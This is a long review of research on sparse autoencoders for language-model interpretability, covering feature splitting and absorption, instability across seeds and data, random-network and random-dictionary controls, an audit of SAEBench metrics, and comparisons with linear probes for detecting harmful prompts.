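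Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could have the wrong latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simple case where all activations lie on one line. An SAE can reconstruct them perfectly with two latents that point 80 degrees to either side of the line, because their sideways parts cancel out. Another SAE can do the same with a pair that leans in a different sideways direction. The latents of one SAE then have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with those of the other, and removing one latent from a pair leaves an error almost three times as long as the activation. A single latent along the line would be simpler, but it would not lower the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE that can use two. To learn whether an SAE has found sensible units, researchers have to examine the latents themselves and check whether they stay the same when the SAE's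 width or random initialization changes.

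## Splitting, absorption and instability in SAEs trained on language models

If a model has one set of features and SAEs find it, the latents should stay much the same when the SAE's width, random initialization or training text changes. Researchers can also test latents on the few properties, such as spelling, that have known right answers.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for the replacement of one latent in a narrow SAE by several in a wider one, as happened with their latent for "the" in mathematical prose. They conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of "true features". In their picture, the model places similar features in nearly the same direction, and a narrow SAE covers each cluster with one latent. If so, a narrow SAE gives a useful summary of the model, and researchers needn't worry much about choosing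 the correct width.

Their most persuasive example concerns base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents has one latent for it, and the SAE with 4,096 has three. One of the three responds more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers could not at first see a rule for the third, but then found that it responds to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction they had not expected a one-layer model to make. They suggested that researchers studying larger models could also use a narrow SAE to find broad categories and a wide one to find finer distinctions. Splitting is an advantage here because it gives researchers a hierarchy to explore.

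*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* offers a rival reading, that wider SAEs collect more combinations of features, and some of Anthropic's evidence fits it equally well. The general latent for "the" makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while the one for algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup". The finer latents therefore match real differences in the model's predictions, but adding a direction for "the" to a direction for topology would probably have a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues also found splitting "more complex than a tree", since latents at one width could both split and merge to form those at the next. A latent that merges two coarser ones looks like a combination, as Till, who proposed the rival reading, would expect. The latent for base64-encoded text is harder for him to explain, because no two common features obviously add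 up to it.

A commenter on Till's post considered the limiting case of an SAE with a separate latent for every input. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with the lowest possible L0 and L1, but it would discard all the structure in the data. Till doubted that an ordinary SAE could do this, because a latent tuned to one direction would also fire on longer activations in nearby directions. A TopK SAE that keeps only one latent active per input avoids his objection, since an activation always projects most strongly onto the latent that points exactly the same way. No real SAE comes close to the limiting case, which would need exponentially many latents, but it implies that the training loss does not make splitting stop at the model's own features. The commenter still thought that sparsity and reconstruction might give researchers a good enough starting point in practice.

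### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their experiments use eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. Suppose we add one latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the SAE with 768. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they classified these as novel.

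Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The larger SAE's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE therefore misses some information that the larger one captures. Comparisons between wider SAEs gave similar results.

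The other latents mostly repeat information that the smaller SAE already has. When the researchers replaced the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE with these, L0 fell and the reconstruction usually improved. Some of these latents are near-copies, and others are narrower versions of a single latent, as Anthropic had described. Still others resemble several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for blue squares would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Widening an SAE adds new information, as Anthropic hoped, but also combinations of latents the smaller SAE already has, as Till predicted.

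To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

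This supports Till's reading, because the latents of a wide SAE contain pieces that a narrow SAE represents separately. But the meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists could lie in the remaining 45%. The wrong answers in the multiple-choice test also came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. And a direction can be a sum of simpler ones and still be a unit that the model uses, like the elephant in Bushnaq's example.

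Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. Someone exploring a model can easily accept that, but it is a problem for enumerative safety, because the narrower SAEs leave things out, the wider ones contain compounds, and no width they tried avoided both faults.

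### Holes in the first-letter latents

Absorption would explain why a latent about Einstein contains a component for the letter E, because a specific latent can take over the direction of a more general one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in toy models and ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

They chose spelling because nobody disputes which words start with S. This let them count both the words a latent wrongly fires on and the words it misses.

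The prompts contained a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word for the model to complete. The team took the activations at that word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. For each probe, they then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar. They tried SAEs of many different sparsities from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, but no SAE's latents did as well as the probes. With a low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. With a high L0, they caught more of these words but also fired on words that began with other letters.

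In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a single latent appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. As the toy model predicts, it does not fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes roughly the same amount in the "starts with S" direction.

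The team then checked whether the model relies on this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. This partly answers the worry that the model might store "short" as one direction. Even if it does, that direction contains the same S component that a probe finds in other words, and the model uses that component for spelling. Someone looking for it would expect the S latent to activate on "short", but the latent doesn't.

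To measure how often absorption happens, the researchers had to separate it from harmless splitting. For example, one SAE has a latent for lower-case l and another for capital L, and together they detect the letter well. The researchers therefore allowed several latents per letter, as long as each extra one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that all of these latents missed but the probe classified correctly. For each word, they found the latent whose removal most damaged the spelling. They counted the word as absorption if that latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect than any other. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe got right.

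Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the team trained on small Llama and Qwen models. Among the Gemma SAEs, it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Reducing width or sparsity causes other problems, because a narrower SAE leaves out more features and a less sparse one has first-letter latents that fire on the wrong words. The true rates of absorption are probably higher than the measured ones, because the method does not count words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

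These misses are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deception. A common kind of deception, such as flattering a customer to make a sale, might have its own latent that has absorbed the general deception direction. The detector would then systematically miss this kind, and the researcher can't look up the exceptions as they could look up spellings in a dictionary. The active latents still carry the information, but the researcher would have to know which of thousands of specific latents contain a little of it. Absorption also makes circuits harder to trace, since a diagram of how the model spells needs the S latent and an extra node for every word whose latent has absorbed it.

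Forum readers questioned how much this matters. One suggested that the latent may be fine but mislabeled, and that it means "starts with E, except for elephant". That label is accurate, but a researcher who wanted a detector for words starting with E still doesn't have one. Another reader worried that spelling might be an unusual case. The reply was that absorption should occur wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, as "noun" accompanies "dog", though this still needed testing.

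### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training to remove the incentive for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested SAEs of increasing width. In their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, as are the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

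Suppose "starts with S" and the part specific to "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and only the S latent belongs to the smaller SAE. If the S latent fires on "short", the smaller SAE misses only the specific part, and its squared error is 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, the smaller SAE reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. With λ at 0.2, absorption would lower the L1 penalty by only about 0.3 over the two reconstructions, less than the increase in error, so the S latent should keep firing. This works only when the specific latent enters at a later stage than the general one. Two latents that enter at the same stage contribute to the same reconstructions, so absorption can still lower the loss.

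At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the information over three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train, but it was better at removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing others. With more latents, it stayed as good or improved on most measures, while other designs often got worse.

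The improvement also appeared in a tiny model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent for female words without such exceptions, as well as specific latents for Lily and Sue.

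Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Their evidence is strong for absorption, and critics who cite absorption as a reason to abandon SAEs should say why their fix isn't enough. One possible reason is that a narrow SAE may mix specific features into its general latents, as chanind and Till had found in a toy model. Another is that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

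### Different seeds, different latents

Anthropic had treated a feature's recurrence across models as a sign that it was real. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a network's initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons.

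In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested Smith's prediction of convergence under conditions that should favour agreement. Their SAEs were trained on the same model and the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

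Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M and found that they shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The researchers also trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Wider SAEs seemed to share a smaller proportion of their latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

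The latents without a partner had lower interpretability scores on average, but many of them were interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well when it would fire. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

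These percentages depend on the SAEs' design. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of narrower L1 SAEs for GPT-2 found over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain why another team had been able to match latents across the layers of Gemma 2.

One possible defence is that a language model has far more rare features than any SAE has latents, so each SAE learns a different selection of real ones. In support of this, the most widely shared latents tended to fire often, and the rarest usually had no match in another SAE. But some latents that fired often had no match either, and the share of unmatched latents seemed to level off above zero as the researchers added seeds. That share should keep falling towards zero if every SAE draws from one fixed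 list of features, though nine SAEs are too few to establish whether the defence is right.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Comparing only decoder directions, they found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less than half as often as the stable ones and were more likely to respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

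Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, together they occupied a similar region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues think SAEs often do something like drawing different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. An unstable latent could then reflect real structure in the model without being a unit of that structure. The region is not very small, though, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions.

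They also pooled the latents of several SAEs, built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This is a practical remedy for someone who wants reproducible latents, although it requires several training runs. It helps less with enumerative safety, because the behaviour that safety researchers most want to find may be rare, and a latent that fires on very few tokens has little effect on average loss.

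### More data and longer training

A model's features don't depend on the text used to train an SAE on it, so latents that change with this text are also suspect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens. They found that 5 million tokens were nearly enough for reconstruction. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data did not consistently reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often had less of it.

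The choice of training data also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, language models could usually describe the latents more accurately than when the SAEs were trained on a random sample of the same size. The random sample gave better reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Cho and others, who found that SAEs trained with different seeds agree more when the language model itself wrote the training text. Other text may contain patterns that the model handles poorly, so an SAE trained on it may learn structure that isn't the model's own.

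Some of the disagreement between seeds may arise because researchers stop training too early. Paulo and Belrose had already found that longer training increased the overlap. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs for much longer, using a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the SAEs' directions agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, so low reconstruction error is a poor signal for when to stop. In a larger language model, Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different widths all reached a similar level of agreement after enough training, which weakens the claim that wider SAEs inevitably diverge.

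*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that longer training brings decoder directions closer together, but that agreement about when latents fire and what effect they have lags behind. Similarity scores can be misleading. In Liu's experiment, restarting latents that had stopped firing briefly raised the average similarity to 0.89, but it soon fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. The final score of 0.73 should be compared with the score of about 0.30 that Liu calculates for two completely random dictionaries. That baseline is well above zero because, in a space of 128 dimensions, a direction's closest match among thousands of random ones is never very far away.

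## Control experiments with random networks and random dictionaries

Liu's comparison with random dictionaries is an example of a null control, in which researchers apply a method where there is nothing to find and check whether it still reports a finding. Suppose that 90% of SAEs trained on real language models get a high interpretability score, and so do 85% of SAEs trained on networks that never learned anything. A high score would then be almost no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though its latents could still be right. Someone who started at even odds that the SAE had found something the model learned should move only to 51% after seeing a high score.

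### Networks with random weights

Anthropic ran a control of this kind in 2023, shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of its one-layer model and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible explanation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

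Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs at many layers of each trained model and of three random versions. In two, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the other had random embeddings too. The third version was Pythia before any training. As a case where SAEs should fail, they also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred.

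Heap and colleagues computed auto-interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE, using the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model texts that activated a latent and had it write an explanation of the latent. They then gave it more texts with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to predict whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

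For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent inputs scored close to 0.5. For smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Anthropic's result for one layer. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well by several measures. The usual substitution test is uninformative here because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

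The latents themselves differed between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has zero entropy, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

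Random networks can produce latents like these because they preserve structure in their input. If an embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths, which an SAE may still be able to recover. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network could make its input look sparser. They left open which of the two effects explains their main result.

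By contrast, an earlier study of chess models, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because concepts in language, such as "serendipitous", are often rare in the text itself, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The chess study also compared latents with known facts about the board instead of written explanations, which is probably a better way to detect what a network has learned.

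### The dead salmon

The first version of the study, from January 2025, had a more provocative title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Some people likened this and other discouraging SAE papers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent activity in its brain because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once. A LessWrong reader asked how much to revise their views in light of the "dead salmon news", since it seemed unlikely that so many talented people had been mistaken.

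Most commenters blamed the scoring. One pointed out that a latent that fires on a single token is the easiest kind for a language model to explain, and that all three random-network examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind. This commenter had once found a latent that tracked position in the text, and did not expect an SAE to find one in a random network. Another was willing to bet that latents from random networks were much worse than those from real ones. Commenters also mentioned Anthropic's earlier control, though one still considered the new study a valid contribution because it covered many layers and several kinds of randomisation. A different commenter found the result unsurprising because SAEs can learn structure in the data that the model doesn't use, as Chughtai and Bushnaq had just argued.

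The entropy measurements support the explanation based on single tokens. But this defence of SAEs also weakens the case for average scores, which researchers had been using as evidence that their SAEs worked. In another forum exchange, a supporter of SAEs proposed looking for kinds of latents that never appear in random networks, including random networks with trained embeddings. Finding such latents would be stronger evidence for SAEs than any average score.

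The version presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026 makes a narrower claim. According to its abstract, high average scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses in its computation. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of how abstract a latent is. Entropy is only a first attempt at such a measure, and it was consistently high for the version with inconsistent inputs, whose latents the language model could hardly explain.

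### Which latents should count

The average interpretability of an SAE's latents can be misleading even without a random network. Callum McDougall of Google DeepMind illustrated this with a hypothetical SAE in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Most of its latents detect bigrams (specific pairs of adjacent tokens). The other latents, one for each dimension of the activation, do all the reconstruction and have no clear meaning.

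With 100,000 latents and 2,000 dimensions, for example, there would be 98,000 bigram detectors and 2,000 uninterpretable latents. If the detectors score 1 and the others score 0, the average score is 0.98. But a token completes only one bigram, so at most one detector is active at a time. If the uninterpretable latents are active on every token, a typical token will have one interpretable active latent and 2,000 uninterpretable ones.

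McDougall proposes weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which lowers the average in this example from 0.98 to about 0.0005. The L0 of about 2,000 would also show that something is wrong with this SAE, but ordinary SAEs have a milder form of the same problem. Some latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these often seem uninterpretable. A plain average weights such a latent the same as one that fires once in a million tokens.

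The DeepMind team compared plain and weighted averages on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Unlike Heap and colleagues, the team had a language model use the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent fired on each text. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true strengths. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across SAE designs. Weighted averages showed that nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, as one would expect if sparsity helps to separate concepts.

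The team also tried a training penalty that discourages latents from firing very often. It removed most of these latents while making reconstruction slightly worse, and the weighted scores tended to improve. One reader objected that a frequent, puzzling latent might be part of a real feature with several dimensions. Breaking it into rarer latents could then improve the score while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. A team member agreed this was quite plausible. Weighting therefore corrects one fault of the average, but it doesn't show whether the latents match the model's own features. It also wouldn't necessarily reveal that a network is random, since a detector for the word "the" is both easy to explain and often active.

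### Planted features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs first on artificial data and then on real models. They built the artificial data from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

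When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about three in a million. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance in this version, and BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common.

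TopK was the exception. According to the abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, three of the four designs tested recovered 7 to 9% of the features. The researchers also ran all four designs on the much larger artificial model in SynthSAEBench. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

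The first artificial test is harder than its ratio of 32 features per dimension suggests, because many features are active at once in only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.1, positive or negative. With 20 features active at strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive direction typically add up to 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. About 40 inactive directions would then appear, by chance, at least as strong as a real active feature. The same estimate gives only about six for a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, with 73,728 random directions and 160 active at a time. The low recovery rates therefore may not carry over to language models. But they show that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, and TopK's better result shows that the other designs could have recovered more than 9%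 from the same data.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder, so the latents' directions never changed. Another had a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third had a frozen encoder, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.

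The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers suspected that SAEs reduce their error largely by making small adjustments to random directions, without finding new ones.

They compared the versions on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. To measure sparse probing, they picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, from other examples, and trained a classifier on it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. To measure causal editing, they used a test called RAVEL. A researcher might replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still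 says that its people speak French. The score is the average of two rates, one for changing the intended fact and the other for leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
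| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the auto-interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents, then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts did. The best partly random version had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. Some of its latents seemed quite abstract, such as one for words expressing kindness. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard metrics don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

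The paper's claim that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses whichever baseline did best on each metric. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. In the paper's own statistical tests, with three training runs per version, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

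The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space have a cosine of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen version's encoder is also trained, and auto-interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The version with a frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

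The researchers partly answered the first of these objections by tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, so that a latent can reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Latents evidently don't need to point accurately at features to get most of the score on either metric.

Another weakness of causal editing is that an edit that changes nothing gets an average score of 0.5, because it never alters the intended fact but also never disturbs the others. In the second Gemma layer and in Llama, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen JumpReLU SAE for Llama scored 0.49 on editing, even though it explained none of the variance and a classifier trained on its latents did no better than guessing. A tie in these layers shows that the test isn't working there, and is very weak evidence of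 which SAE is better.

A summary posted with the paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research, calls SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In the paper's milder conclusion, Korznikov and colleagues write that they intend their results to encourage stricter evaluation, not to judge SAEs in general. They ask developers of new SAE designs to train all three baselines, preferably several times, and to report the gap between the new design and the baselines on each metric.

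### An audit of the standard tests

Many of these metrics come from SAEBench, the test suite that most developers use to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of its evaluations. Chanin ran each evaluation repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked scores during training, and, where possible, compared the scores with how well SAEs recovered known features in SynthSAEBench.

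Two of the evaluations did so badly that he advises against using them. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, researchers train a classifier for each of several professions, switch off the latents that most affect one classifier, and measure how much more its accuracy drops than that of the others.

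When researchers switched off 500 latents, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. For the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions. At the usual setting of ten latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation scores at that setting had practically no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

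Sparse probing did better, but small differences in its scores mean little. With the original five datasets and a single latent, the scores of two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before a single run of each is reliable evidence that one is better. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.03, between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder, although they averaged three runs. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 with 16 latents, while the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore score almost the same on sparse probing even if one has recovered the features much better. This weakens both the case that random baselines are as good as trained SAEs and any claim that a high score proves an SAE is good.

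Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. On several metrics, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only 7 of 34 scores. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were two versions of a newer probing test and one of the RAVEL scores.

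The newer probing test, sae-probes, was the most reliable evaluation in the audit. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully, and Chanin thinks similar changes could improve the rest of the suite. No evaluation distinguished SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error did, but in toy models an SAE with the wrong latents can have lower reconstruction error than one with the right latents.

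## Contests with simpler methods on practical tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these measurement problems by testing SAEs on a practical task with a known right answer, such as detecting harmful requests, and comparing them with the methods people would otherwise use. A task like this, which can be described without mentioning interpretability, is called a downstream task. Scoring it doesn't require knowing the model's true features. From late 2024, several teams ran such comparisons, and SAEs lost most of them.

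### Detecting harmful requests

The contest that drew the most attention on the forum came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already let people do something useful that was hard to do before. The team chose to test them on recognising prompts that ask for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

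The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. With thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful examples happened to be longer than the harmless ones, for instance, it might partly learn to detect length. A probe limited to a few SAE latents is less able to fit such patterns. If the latents stand for concepts like danger or violence, the probe has to rely on those and should keep working on new kinds of prompt. The team therefore expected linear probes to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought SAE probes might do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data.

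The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The OOD prompts came from other collections. Some harmful requests were disguised in ways that did not occur in training, and some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set.

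The team then allowed the SAE probe between 2 and 50 latents. They chose the latents either by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by regression with an L1 penalty, and the two methods gave similar results. With five or more latents, the SAE probe closed most of the gap to the linear probe. With about 20, it fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind. It did clearly worse on the OOD prompts, while the linear probe performed almost as well as before, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

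They worried that the comparison was unfair, because they had trained their SAEs only on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the chat model's replies. Training new SAEs on real chats helped, and so did fine-tuning the old ones by briefly continuing their training on chats. Single latents from the fine-tuned SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Other changes, such as adding the harmful prompts to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

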